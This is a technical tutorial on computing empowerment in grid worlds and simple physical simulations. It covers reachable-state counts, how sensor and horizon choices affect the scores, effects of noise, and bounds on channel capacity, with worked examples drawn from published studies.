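The easiest way to test a program is to compare its counts with the open-grid values in the table. If it gives 121 cells instead of 221 at a horizon of ten, it has probably left out the stay action. If the agent has no stay action and the program still gives 221, it is probably adding new states to the old set instead of replacing that set. At a horizon of zero, the count should be one and the empowerment zero.

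A single blocked cell tests how the program handles obstacles. If the cell immediately east of the agent is blocked and the horizon is five, an agent with a stay action should reach 58 cells. It can't enter the blocked cell, and it can't reach the cells four and five steps to the east because the detour adds two moves. The logarithm of 58 is 5.86 bits, which matches the lowest value that Klyubin and colleagues found around an immovable box.

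The action limit and the sensor limit apply to every map. An agent that moves one cell at a time can reach at most 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, with or without walls. If the agent can stay put without anything else changing, a longer horizon never lowers the count. In a connected maze of 100 cells, a long enough horizon should give every cell the same empowerment, log₂ 100 bits.

Empowerment values can appear to disagree when they are in different units. The sampling curves in the 2014 paper use natural logarithms, so ten reachable states give an empowerment of about 2.30 nats, which equals 3.32 bits. Comparing the state counts avoids this problem.

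The most thorough check is to calculate the channel capacity on a small grid with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and compare it with the logarithm of the count. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows that this is practical. In a deterministic four-room world, with a horizon of five and up to nine actions per cell, the full calculation typically converged in three or four iterations. One update from a uniform start is enough in a deterministic world, so a result that keeps changing after the second update suggests an error in the program or some randomness in the world. If the result settles below the logarithm of the count, two likely causes are noise in the table of outcomes and sequences that started with a probability of zero.

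## Deciding which end states count as different

Empowerment counts distinct sensor readings, so two end states that produce the same reading count once, however much they differ in other ways. Whoever calculates empowerment usually chooses the sensor too, and different choices can give different scores for the same agent in the same world.

In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) proves that the counting formula holds for every description of the end state, as long as the starting state and the actions determine the description's value. Csaky also proves that a coarser sensor never raises the score. The score stays the same only if the sensor still gives every reachable state a different reading.

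Some definitions make the choice explicit. The one in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a matrix that selects which components of the state the agent's sensor reads.

### A box that the agent may or may not push

In their 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on an infinite grid and calculated five-step empowerment for every starting cell around it. The agent could move in four directions or stay put. In two of their four maps, the box was fixed, and an agent that tried to walk into it stayed where it was. In the other two, an agent that walked into the box pushed it one cell further and moved into its place. The sensor measured either the agent's position alone or both the agent's position and the box's.

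| Sensor reports | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 readings) | 5.93 bits everywhere (61 readings) |
| Agent's and box's positions | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 readings) | 5.93 to 7.79 bits (61 to 221 readings) |

A fixed box next to the agent, like any blocked cell, reduces the number of reachable cells from 61 to 58. The agent can't reach the box's own cell or the two farthest cells straight behind it. The count is also 58 if the box is two or three cells away in a straight line, then rises to 59 at four cells and 60 at five. A box in a different row and column from the agent removes only its own cell, because the agent can reach every other cell by an equally short route. Klyubin and colleagues write that empowerment is lower the closer the agent is to the box, but this is only roughly true. The count is 60 when the agent is diagonally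 next to the box, but 58 when it is three cells away in a straight line.

Whether the agent can sense the fixed box makes no difference to the score, because the box never moves and so adds no new readings. The box lowers the score either way, since it limits where the agent can go.

A pushable box never blocks the agent, so every move takes the agent to the same cell as it would on an empty grid. If the sensor reports only the agent's position, the count is 61 everywhere and the map is flat, even if the agent moves the box.

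With both positions sensed, the highest score belongs to an agent that starts in the same cell as the box, which stays behind when the agent leaves. Its 221 combinations of agent and box positions break down as follows:

- In 61 combinations, the box has not moved.
- To push the box east, the agent has to step west and then east again, which leaves three moves. It can finish in 22 different cells with the box one cell east of where it began, 11 with the box two cells east, 4 with it three cells east, and 1 with it four cells east. That makes 38 combinations for each of the four directions, or 152 in total.
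- In the remaining eight, the agent has pushed the box around a corner, for example one cell east and then one cell north.

The open grid also has 221 end cells at a horizon of ten, but this is a coincidence. An agent that starts next to the box has 179 combinations, or 7.48 bits.

Salge and colleagues point out that a better sensor lets an agent distinguish more world states but not produce more of them. They suggest that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could give it a location sensor. Such sensor choices qualify the claim that empowerment needs no task-specific design. Klyubin and colleagues emphasise that nobody had to encode the box into the measure. That is true for the fixed box, but the peak around the pushable box appears only because the researchers included the box's position in the sensor reading.

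Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, found a similar peak in a simulated taxi world, a five-by-five grid in which the state includes the passenger's location and destination. Three-step empowerment was higher at and near where a passenger was waiting, because the taxi could pick the passenger up. If the state had left out the passenger's location, the pick-up would not have added any reachable states.

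### Independent parts add bits

If an end state has two parts and the agent can produce every combination of their values, the number of end states is the product of the number of values for each part, and its logarithm is the sum of the two parts' scores. A switch that the agent can leave on or off doubles the count and adds one bit, so k switches add k bits, however trivial they are. If the agent on the open grid could also set ten lamps as it walked, its five-step score would rise from 5.93 to 15.93 bits.

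A switch adds less than a full bit if flipping it takes moves. Suppose flipping a lamp takes one of the agent's five moves. The agent can reach 61 cells with the lamp unchanged, but with the lamp flipped it can reach only the 41 cells within four moves. These 102 end states give 6.67 bits, so the lamp adds about 0.74 bits. Pushing a box also takes moves. An agent that starts in the box's cell can finish in any of 61 cells and leave the box in any of 21, but it can produce only 221 of the 1,281 combinations.

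Switches that the agent can set from anywhere without using up moves raise every state's score equally, so the ranking of states stays the same. Switches that can be set only in one place can change the ranking. In a large room, an agent can reach 21 cells in five moves from a corner and 61 from the middle. If the agent can also set two on/off switches in the corner, and only there, without using up a move, each of the 21 cells can be combined with four switch settings. The corner's count rises to 84, which is higher than the middle's.

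Csaky built a benchmark around this problem. The agent can either inspect a hidden four-bit variable that its task depends on or set an irrelevant eight-bit variable. An agent that maximises empowerment sets the irrelevant variable. It then has to guess the hidden value and is right one time in 16.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a robot chooses between two ways of helping a human over three steps. In one, the human can flip any of seven toggles, one per step, but the toggles are irrelevant to any goal the human might have. In the other, the toggles are frozen and the human can enter any one of four rooms, each of which fulfils a different possible goal.

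The scores are based on whole trajectories rather than end states. At each of three steps, the human can flip one of seven toggles or wait, which makes 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. With the rooms, the human can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout, which makes 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. Counting only end states lowers both scores. At most three of the seven toggles can have changed by the end, which gives 64 states, or 6 bits. The human can finish in one of the four rooms or outside them, which gives five states, or 2.32 bits. The toggles score higher under both methods, even though they are useless. Whether a measure of power should weight options by their worth is a separate question.

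### Sensors that record the path

On an open grid, the five actions lead to five different cells. A sensor that records every cell along the way therefore gives a different reading for each of the 5ⁿ action sequences of length n, and the score is n log₂ 5 bits from every starting cell. At a horizon of five, that is 11.61 bits, compared with 5.93 for a sensor that records only the final cell. The higher score is the maximum the actions allow, so it depends only on the number of actions and the horizon.

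Walls still affect this score, because trying to walk into a wall looks the same as standing still. From a cell next to a long straight wall, the agent can trace 1,558 different five-move paths instead of 3,125, which lowers its score by about one bit.

Salge and colleagues note that if the sensor recorded the agent's actions instead of its positions, every action sequence would produce a different reading, so every state would have the same score. Even an agent walled in on all sides would score 11.61 bits. Long horizons can also make scores more alike across a map, for a different reason.

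### Resolution in continuous worlds

Positions, angles and speeds in physical systems vary continuously, so counting end states requires deciding how far apart two must be to count as different. Jung and colleagues point out that without such a threshold, almost every action sequence in a deterministic simulation usually ends in a slightly different state and so counts as a separate outcome. Every state then scores n log₂ |A|, the highest possible value, so the scores do not distinguish states that give the agent more control from those that give it less.

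One remedy is binning, which divides a variable's range into intervals and treats all values in an interval as the same reading. The number of distinct end states can then depend on where the boundaries lie. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent on a line can move by 0.2 at each step, and a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, a step to the left gives a reading of 1 and a step to the right gives 2. From 1.0, every step gives 1. The agent therefore seems to have one bit of empowerment at 1.5 and none at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. If the agent's actual sensor rounded this way, the difference would be real.

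Very narrow bins bring back the original problem, because each sequence again gets its own reading, while very wide bins hide real differences. Bin widths can also be adjusted to the data so that each bin contains about the same number of outcomes. Salge and colleagues warn that the same adjusted bins must then be used for every starting state, or the scores will not be comparable.

The other remedy is to add random noise to the end state. Two outcomes that are far apart compared with the noise then count as almost two, and two that are very close count as little more than one. This avoids sharp boundaries, but the score in bits can then be read as the base-2 logarithm of an effective number of outcomes, which may not be a whole number.

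Jung and colleagues added normally distributed noise to three simulated systems: a pendulum driven by a weak motor, a bicycle, and a two-link gymnast swinging from a bar. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in every state variable for the pendulum and the gymnast, and about 0.03 for the bicycle. At each step, the agent chose the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum up and balanced it, kept the bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions, and brought the gymnast into a handstand. For the handstand, the agent had an extra action, a ready-made balancing controller that works only near the top.

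The researchers had to find suitable noise levels by trial and error. If the noise is too small compared with the distances between outcomes, every state scores close to the maximum. If it is too large, the effects of different actions become hard to tell apart. Using the same noise for every variable also makes the score depend on the units. If the pendulum's angles were in degrees instead of radians, the same numerical noise would be about 57 times smaller relative to its movements.

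*C-STEP* (2026) argues that the amount of noise does not affect which states score highest. For a single variable with noise of standard deviation ε, it gives the capacity in nats as

C = max over p(a) of h(outcome without noise) − ln(ε√(2πe))

where h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. The second term is the same in every state, so changing ε shifts all scores equally. If the agent can reach every point in an interval of length L, the first term is ln L, and the effective number of outcomes is L divided by about 4.13ε. The count has become a length measured in units of the noise, and halving the noise adds one bit everywhere.

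This seems to contradict Jung and colleagues' experience, but the formula is an approximation. It replaces the entropy of the noisy outcome with the entropy of the outcome without noise. The two are close only if the noise is small compared with the range of outcomes and the outcomes fill that range continuously. Jung and colleagues' agents had only 125 action sequences for the pendulum and 243 for the gymnast, so their outcomes were separate points. As the noise shrinks, such an agent's score stops rising once all its outcomes are distinguishable, and differences in score between states can disappear.

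### Balancing a pole

In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues combined bins with a form of noise. They simulated a pole hinged to the top of a cart, which the agent could push left or right with a fixed force. The horizon was ten pushes, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 action sequences. The sensor reported only the pole's angle, in 101 equal bins. The bins limited the score to log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits, although the action sequences alone would have allowed 10.

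Small differences in the starting state can have large effects on a falling pole. The researchers therefore replaced each starting state with 625 slightly different ones, using five values for each of the four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The same sequence of pushes could then end in several bins, so they calculated the channel capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm instead of counting bins.

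When only the starting angle varied and everything else began at rest, the upright pole had the highest empowerment. Beyond a critical angle, the score dropped abruptly to zero because the pole fell whatever the agent did. When the pole's initial angular speed also varied, some leaning poles that were swinging back towards the vertical scored 0.07 bits more than the upright pole, which is equivalent to about 5% more effective outcomes. But the agent could not reach these states through its own pushes. When it always chose the push that led to the higher expected empowerment, it balanced the pole, although nobody had given it that goal.

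The choice of sensor contributed to this result. A cart whose pole has fallen can still roll left or right, so if the sensor had also measured the cart's position, a fallen pole would not have scored zero. The bin boundaries are less likely to explain the balancing, since Jung and colleagues used added noise instead of bins and their agent also balanced its pendulum.

### Testing a state description

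A ranking of states is more convincing if it stays the same under reasonable changes to how the states are described. One such change is to split states by adding a feature the agent cannot affect, such as a clock. The clock always shows the same time after exactly n steps, so the count should not change. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise finds that such features do not affect which actions empowerment selects. If adding a feature to the sensor changes the count in a deterministic world, the agent can influence that feature.

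Another test is to merge states by leaving out a component and see whether the ranking changes. In the room with two switches in the corner, 84 states are reachable from the corner and 61 from the middle. If the state description leaves out the switches, the corner's count falls to 21 while the middle's stays at 61, so the corner ranks higher only if different switch settings count as different states.

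If at most m readings merge into one, the count falls by at most a factor of m, and the score by at most log₂ m bits. A state that leads another by more than log₂ m bits will therefore stay ahead after merging. Merging the four settings of the two switches can lower a score by up to two bits, and the corner led by only 0.46 bits, so this limit does not rule out a reversal.

When states are grouped into bins, moving the bin boundaries can show whether a pattern in empowerment comes from the binning. Suppose a sensor on an open grid reports only which three-by-three block of cells the agent is in. With a horizon of one, empowerment is zero at the centre of a block, one bit in the middle of a side, and 1.58 bits at a corner. If the blocks shift one cell to the east, this pattern shifts with them, so it comes from the blocks and not from the grid.

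If most states score close to n log₂ |A|, the resolution is probably too fine. The resolution can be tested by halving and doubling the bin width or the noise. The scores will usually change, but this is harmless if they all change by about the same amount. Csaky proves a general result that makes this precise. If switching from one description to another changes the scores by between a (the smallest change) and b (the largest), then the state that is best under either description scores at most b − a below the best state under the other.

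Some agents can adjust their own sensors. An agent that can only point its camera at one of four different pictures has two bits of empowerment over the camera image, even though it changes nothing else in the room. Repeating the calculation with the camera fixed shows how much of the score comes from changing the world rather than the view.

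## Choosing the horizon and reading a maze map

An empowerment map colours each cell of a grid or maze by its empowerment. The same maze can produce very different maps depending on how many steps ahead the agent looks.

### One maze at four horizons

Klyubin and colleagues mapped a maze of 10 × 10 cells in 2005, with thin walls between some cells. The agent had the same five actions as on the open grid, and its sensor gave the cell it was in. Raising two to the power of a published score gives the number of reachable cells. The last column of the table gives the counts for a 10 × 10 room without inner walls, starting from a corner cell and from a central one.

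| Horizon | Lowest and highest score in the maze (bits) | Reachable cells in the maze | Reachable cells in an empty room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 | 6 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 | 21 to 59 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 | 22 or 23 to 85 | 64 to 100 |

The lowest ten-step score, 4.50 bits, is not the base-2 logarithm of a whole number. The closest are the logarithms of 22 and 23, which are 4.46 and 4.52. Both round to 4.5, so the researchers may have rounded to one decimal place.

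The one-step map shows only how many sides of a cell are open. A dead end scores 1 bit, because the agent can stay or leave by the one open side, and a cell with no walls scores 2.32 bits. Salge and colleagues write that this map has five different values, but the fifth would require a cell walled in on all sides, and the lowest published score shows that this maze has none. They also point out that an agent in the middle of a tiny room, with the walls just one step away, has the same one-step score as an agent in an open field.

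At two steps, the lowest count is three, for a dead end that opens into a narrow passage, where the agent can stay, move one cell or move two. The highest is 13, the same as on an open grid, so there is at least one cell where walls don't reduce the count. At five steps, the inner walls lower even the highest count, to 46 from a maximum of 59 in an empty room. The map now separates well-connected areas from long detours. At ten steps, the agent can reach all but 15 cells of the maze from the best cell, but less than a quarter of the maze from the worst.

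Klyubin and colleagues shaded each map on its own scale, so a dark cell in one map may have a lower score than a pale cell in another. The gap between the best and worst cells is 1.32 bits at a horizon of one step, about 2.1 bits at two and five steps, and about 1.9 bits at ten. It falls to zero when the horizon is long enough.

### When a local count reflects a global position

Klyubin and colleagues also calculated each cell's average distance to all other cells along the shortest paths. The averages ran from roughly 6 to 16 moves. Cells with lower averages tended to have higher ten-step scores, although the relation was rough. The relation is still interesting because average distance depends on the whole maze, while a ten-step score depends only on the part within ten moves.

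A short calculation shows where the relation comes from. Suppose a maze has N cells and the agent has a stay action, so that |Rₖ| is the number of cells within k moves of the start. Then

average distance to the other cells = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (N − |Rₖ|)

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A cell that is d moves away is missing from the first d counts, from k = 0 to k = d − 1, and therefore adds exactly d to the sum.

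Average distance combines the counts at all horizons, while an n-step score uses only one. If one cell has a higher count than another at every horizon until both can reach the whole maze, it also has the lower average distance. The two measures can disagree only if a cell has the higher count at some horizons and the lower count at others. Such disagreement is less likely to matter in a maze with similar walls throughout than in a world whose regions differ.

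For example, suppose two square rooms of 11 × 11 cells are joined by a straight corridor, 20 cells long, that begins in the middle of a side of each room. A cell in the middle of the corridor is on average 17.3 moves from the other cells, compared with 19.4 for the centre of either room, so it is more central by that measure. But in five moves an agent that starts there can reach only 11 cells, while one that starts at a room's centre can reach 61. More cells are reachable from the room's centre up to a horizon of 17 moves, when the counts are 133 and 125. At 18 moves, more are reachable from the corridor, 147 compared with 134.

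Average distance is not always the better guide. Klyubin and colleagues mention an agent that has to avoid a predator. A map of average distances would not help this agent much. Empowerment can take the predator into account if all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, because a dead agent's empowerment is then zero.

### The closeness-centrality study

*On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) tested the relation on much larger state spaces. It treated each state of the world as a node in a graph, with links for the agent's actions, and compared n-step empowerment with closeness centrality, a standard measure from network analysis. A node's closeness centrality is one divided by the sum of the shortest distances from it to all other nodes, so nodes close to the others score high.

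Their first world was the infinite grid with a pushable box, where the sensor reports the positions of both the agent and the box. The sum of distances over an infinite world is infinite, so they included only the 419,121 states the agent could reach within 30 moves from a start on top of the box. They then calculated empowerment at horizons of three, five and seven for the states in which the box had not moved.

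When the box was within reach, empowerment rose with closeness centrality, a correlation the researchers describe as very strong. When the box was out of reach, empowerment stayed at the open-grid value for each horizon, from 4.64 bits for three steps to 6.82 for seven, even though closeness centrality continued to fall as the agent moved farther away. A longer horizon only increased the distance at which empowerment became constant.

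Limiting the graph to states near the box could have produced part of the correlation, since the state from which a graph grows tends to end up near its centre. The researchers compared graphs of 20, 25 and 30 moves and found that their centrality values were almost proportional to one another. In a later thesis, Anthony also grew the graph from two other starting positions, which changed the centrality values but not the pattern. The cut-off alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the study covers only one kind of object in an otherwise uniform world.

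The second world was a random network of 400,000 nodes in which a few nodes had many links and most had few. The researchers built it by adding nodes one at a time and linking each to three existing nodes, favoring those that already had many links. Even two-step empowerment correlated strongly with centrality among the most central nodes. At longer horizons, up to seven steps, the correlation weakened for these nodes because they could all reach nearly the whole network. Empowerment cannot exceed log₂ 400,000, or about 18.6 bits, and many central nodes came close to that limit.

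Anthony describes a world where the correlation should fail even though the agent can reach something interesting. Dozens of boxes are spread evenly over an area. The most central position is in the middle, but an agent with a short horizon can push only the nearest box. Its empowerment map would have a small peak at each box, all of equal height, so the peaks would not distinguish the middle from anywhere else there is a box.

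Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet characterised, even partially, the worlds in which empowerment correlates with such global properties. They suspected that the correlation requires a fairly uniform world, without separate pockets that follow different local rules. Ji and colleagues have since proved a general theorem about empowerment and centrality, but the centre in their theorem is a probability distribution over future states. Each policy available to the agent produces one such distribution. The centre is the single distribution whose distance to the farthest of these is smallest, and empowerment equals that distance. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in bits is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from one distribution using a code designed for another.

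With a fixed horizon and deterministic transitions, this reduces to counting reachable end states. If the agent can reach k of them, the central distribution gives each a probability of 1/k, and a future in which one of them is certain is log₂ k bits from that distribution. A high score means that the agent can bring about widely separated futures from its current state. The corridor between the two rooms shows that this is different from having a low average distance to the rest of the map.

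Ji and colleagues also relate empowerment to the time it takes to reach a state, but they measure this time in attempts that all begin from the same state. An agent that picks one of k end states at random each time needs k attempts on average to reach a particular one. If it commits to the right action sequence, it needs one attempt. The base-2 logarithms of these two numbers differ by log₂ k.

### Horizons that are too short or too long

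Anthony calls the problem with too short a horizon "blindness", because the agent cannot detect a box, door or exit just beyond its reach. The problem with too long a horizon is "boredom", because the agent can reach everything from everywhere, so all states look the same to it.

Every cell in the 10 × 10 maze has the same empowerment once the horizon is at least as long as the longest of the maze's shortest paths. No shortest path through 100 cells can be longer than 99 moves, so with a horizon of 100, Salge and colleagues get log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, everywhere. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that can do everything find no structure in the world to guide them. The scores are correct, since an agent with 100 moves can finish in any cell from any starting point, and the score doesn't depend on how long the trip takes.

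Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found the same effect in a deterministic grid world with five actions. They made maps for horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32, and the last was mostly uniform. To avoid choosing a single horizon, they proposed adding up the scores for many:

discounted empowerment of s = Σ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s)

Here k runs from zero to the length of an episode, and λ, which is above zero and at most one, sets how quickly the weights fall. In a deterministic world, every term is still the logarithm of a count. Horizons at which all cells have the same score add the same amount to each cell, so they no longer hide the differences at shorter horizons.

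Schneider and colleagues say that this removes the need to find a suitable horizon. It does avoid a flat map, but λ has to be chosen instead, and some cells can rank above others whatever its value. In the world with two rooms and a corridor, empowerment summed over horizons up to 17 is about 30 bits higher at the room's centre than in the corridor. Summed over all longer horizons, it is only about 11 bits higher in the corridor. Because the weights never increase with k, the room's centre has the higher weighted sum for every permitted λ, even though the corridor is closer to the other cells on average.

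For an unknown world, Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the lowest possible horizon and raising it only if the agent detects no differences. This would have worked in the box world, where the scores away from the box are all the same. It would fail in the two rooms, because one-step scores differ there: the agent can reach three cells from the corridor and five from the room's centre. The agent would therefore keep the one-step horizon and never discover the corridor's advantage.

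The set-based program for counting states finds the reachable set for every shorter horizon on its way to the n-step count, so a researcher can record all these counts and see where the ranking of two states changes. If the ranking is the same at 5, 10 and 20 steps, the exact choice of horizon hardly matters. If it changes, the researcher needs a reason for preferring one horizon, such as the number of moves the agent will have before it learns its task.

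A very long horizon is still useful for detecting moves that the agent cannot undo. Suppose ten of the 100 cells form a pit that the agent can enter but not leave, and that it can move freely within the pit. With enough moves, every cell outside the pit scores 6.64 bits and every cell inside it scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The drop in score on the map shows where the agent would enter the pit and be unable to return.

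A short horizon can miss such traps. Anthony describes two starting states from which an agent can reach equally many states in three steps. All the end states reached from one start are dead ends, while those reached from the other lead to many more states. Three-step empowerment is the same for both because it depends only on the number of end states. A horizon of four or more would distinguish them.

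### How fast the score grows

The range of useful horizons depends on how quickly the number of reachable states grows. In n steps, an agent with a stay action can reach 2n + 1 cells in a long corridor and 2n² + 2n + 1 on an open grid. If an agent has two actions at each step and its paths never meet again, as in a branching tree, it can reach 2ⁿ end states.

| Horizon | Corridor (bits) | Open grid (bits) | Two-way branching tree (bits) |
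|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.93 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 7.79 | 10 |
| 20 | 5.36 | 9.72 | 20 |

In the corridor, empowerment grows logarithmically with the horizon, as on the grid, but doubling a long horizon adds about one bit instead of two. In the tree, it grows linearly, by one bit per step.

The effect of a local feature depends on how the number of reachable states grows with the horizon. On an open grid, an agent next to a long straight wall can reach (n + 1)² cells within n steps. As the horizon grows, this approaches half the number it could reach without the wall, so the wall never reduces empowerment by more than one bit. In a corner formed by two long walls, the loss approaches two bits. But if one state leads into a tree with three branches at each step and another into a tree with two, the difference in empowerment grows by 0.58 bits per step. After ten steps the counts are 59,049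 and 1,024, a difference of 5.85 bits. In branching worlds, an agent that maximises empowerment over a long horizon will therefore strongly favour the region that branches fastest, even if it has to give up several nearby options to get there.

The number of reachable states in a finite world cannot grow forever. In the network of 400,000 nodes, the number of reachable nodes multiplied with each step until the size of the network limited it. Anthony found blindness among the less central nodes at two steps and boredom among the most central ones at seven. The 10 × 10 maze has only 100 cells, but empowerment still differed by nearly two bits between cells at ten steps.

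### Rooms, doors and keys

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* contains empowerment maps of several rooms at a horizon of five. Mohamed and Rezende calculated exact scores with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and compared them with approximate scores that a neural network learned from images. Both sets of scores peaked at the centre of a large room, at the junction of the arms in a cross-shaped room, and near both doors in a pair of rooms.

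In a large room, many cells around the centre can share the highest empowerment. In an empty room of 20 × 20 cells, for example, the central 100 cells are all far enough from the walls for an agent to reach the maximum of 61 cells within five moves.

At short horizons, a doorway can have lower empowerment than the centre of a room, because the walls beside it restrict the agent. Suppose two rooms of 5 × 5 cells are joined by a doorway one cell deep in the middle of their shared wall. With two moves, an agent can reach 13 cells from the centre of a room but only 9 from the doorway. With five moves, it can reach 30 cells from the centre and 39 from the doorway. The doorway overtakes the centre at a horizon of four, when an agent starting from the centre begins to run out of new cells in its own room.

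Mohamed and Rezende also placed a key in one of two rooms separated by a locked door. Scores were highest around the key before the agent picked it up, and close to the door afterward. The number of reachable end states explains both peaks. Near the key, the agent can finish many of its routes either with or without the key, which adds end states. Once it holds the key, it can reach the cells behind the door, but only if it starts close enough to get through the door within five moves.

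Ji and colleagues found a different peak in a 5 × 5 grid, parts of which were closed to an agent without a key. The agent could pick up or put down the key in only one cell, at the top of a hallway. An agent that started at the bottom without the key walked up, took it, and returned to the centre of the grid, where its score was highest. It did not stay near the key or near one of the newly opened areas, because its horizon was long compared with the size of the grid.

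Ji and colleagues read the sensor at a random time. At each point, the agent takes another step with probability γ, a discount factor between zero and one, and otherwise the sensor is read. The reading therefore comes immediately with probability 1 − γ, after one step with probability γ(1 − γ), and so on. The average delay is γ/(1 − γ) steps, which is one step for γ = 0.5, 19 for γ = 0.95 and 99 for the γ = 0.99 used in the key experiment.

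Two 8 × 8 grids show the effect of changing the discount factor γ. Each is divided by a wall with one opening, which is in the middle of the wall in one grid and at the edge in the other. With the opening in the middle, the highest scores were at the opening for both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95. With the opening at the edge, the highest scores were in the middle of the two halves at γ = 0.5 but moved to the opening at γ = 0.95. A published map that shows high empowerment at a bottleneck may therefore depend on the discount factor as well as on the walls.

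### Why a random stopping time ends the exact count

An example from Ji and colleagues shows how much a random stopping time can lower empowerment, even in a deterministic environment. An agent stands in a hall with k doors, and each of its k actions takes it through a different door into a room it can never leave. With a fixed horizon of one or more steps, the agent's empowerment is log₂ k bits.

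Now suppose the sensor is read at a random time with discount factor γ. With probability 1 − γ, the reading comes before the agent has moved and shows the hall, whichever door the agent was about to choose. Otherwise it shows the chosen room. This is an erasure channel, in which a message either arrives intact or is lost, and the receiver can tell which.

If Z is the agent's choice of door, a reading of the hall leaves all the uncertainty about Z, and a reading of a room leaves none. The mutual information is therefore

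I(Z; S) = H(Z) − (1 − γ) H(Z) = γ H(Z)

H(Z) is largest when the agent chooses each door equally often, so the capacity is γ log₂ k. With four doors and γ = 0.5, this is one bit, equivalent to two reliable outcomes. Taking the logarithm of the number of possible readings gives 2.32 bits for the hall and four rooms, or two bits for the rooms alone. Both values are too high because the agent cannot be sure of reaching any particular room.

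The result assumes that the agent must leave the hall at once. If it could stand still, staying would be one more message it could send. With four doors and γ = 0.95, this would raise the capacity from 1.90 to about 2.09 bits.

Random stopping also makes distant options worth less. If the agent first has to cross an antechamber, so that the rooms are two steps away, the reading shows a room only with probability γ², and the capacity is γ² log₂ k. For example, suppose one hall has four rooms one step away and another has eight rooms two steps away. At a fixed horizon of two, the second hall has the higher capacity, with three bits against two. With random stopping, the first hall has the higher capacity when γ is below 2/3 (1 bit against 0.75 at γ = 0.5), and the second does when γ is above 2/3 (2.71 bits against 1.90 at γ = 0.95).

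This discounting also keeps maps with a high γ from becoming flat, as maps with a long fixed horizon do. In an open grid of 5 × 5 cells, an agent with a stay action can get from any cell to any other within eight moves, so at a fixed horizon of 19 every cell scores log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. Ji and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in such a grid, which also gives an average of 19 steps, and still found the highest score at the centre. An agent starting at the centre reaches its chosen cell sooner on average, so it is less likely to still be on the way when its position is read.

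## Where noise breaks the count

Noise in the world breaks the count for the same reason as a random stopping time does. The proof of the counting formula needs H(Sₙ | A, s), the uncertainty about the end state that remains once the action sequence is known, to be zero. With noise, one sequence can lead to several end states, so this term can be above zero. If k end states are possible, the count exceeds empowerment by

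log₂ k − Eₙ(s) = [log₂ k − H(Sₙ | s)] + H(Sₙ | A, s)

with both entropies calculated for the action probabilities that maximise the mutual information. The part in brackets is above zero when those probabilities make some end states likelier than others.

Some descriptions of empowerment apply the count of reachable states to noisy environments. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) defines empowerment for an environment with random transitions, then explains that the capacity essentially computes the number of different next states. That explanation is correct without noise, except that it omits the logarithm. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* limits the count to channels without noise.

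### Upper and lower bounds

Under noise, an end state is possibly reachable if some action sequence produces it with probability above zero, and surely reachable if some sequence produces it with probability one. Call a set of action sequences non-overlapping if no end state can result from more than one of them, and let M be the size of the largest such set. For an agent that fixes its actions in advance,

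log₂(number surely reachable) ≤ log₂ M ≤ Eₙ(s) ≤ log₂(number possibly reachable)

For the left inequality, we can choose, for each surely reachable end state, one sequence that leads there with certainty. Each of these sequences has a single outcome, different from the others, so they do not overlap, and M is at least the number of these sequences. If no end state is surely reachable, the left side is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, so the inequality holds.

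The middle inequality holds because the agent can choose each of M non-overlapping sequences with probability 1/M. The end state then identifies the sequence, so H(A | Sₙ, s) = 0. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A | s) − H(A | Sₙ, s) = log₂ M. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all action probabilities, so it is at least log₂ M.

The right inequality holds for the same reason as the sensor limit: mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the end state.

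Of the two published definitions of the reachable set, the one that Salge and colleagues use gives the upper bound in this chain under noise, and the one in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives the lower bound.

M is also the largest number of options from which the agent can make a single choice that the outcome always reveals. Empowerment can be higher than log₂ M because it also counts partial control.

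### When the count is still exact

Empowerment equals the upper bound exactly when every possibly reachable end state is also surely reachable.

One direction follows from the chain. If the two sets are the same, its two ends are equal, and empowerment lies between them.

For the other direction, suppose that k end states are possible and that empowerment is log₂ k. The maximising probabilities then give

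H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s) = log₂ k

The entropy of the end state is at most log₂ k and the conditional entropy is at least zero, so H(Sₙ | s) must be log₂ k and H(Sₙ | A, s) must be zero. The first equality means that all k end states are equally likely, so for each one the agent uses some sequence that can lead there. The second means that every sequence the agent uses has only one possible end state. Each of the k end states is therefore surely reachable, because some sequence leads to it with certainty.

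Some noise therefore leaves empowerment unchanged. Suppose an agent on the open grid has its usual five actions and a sixth that carries out one of the five at random. The sixth action leads only to cells that the agent can also reach with certainty, so the count is still five and empowerment is still log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The maximising probabilities give the sixth action a probability of zero.

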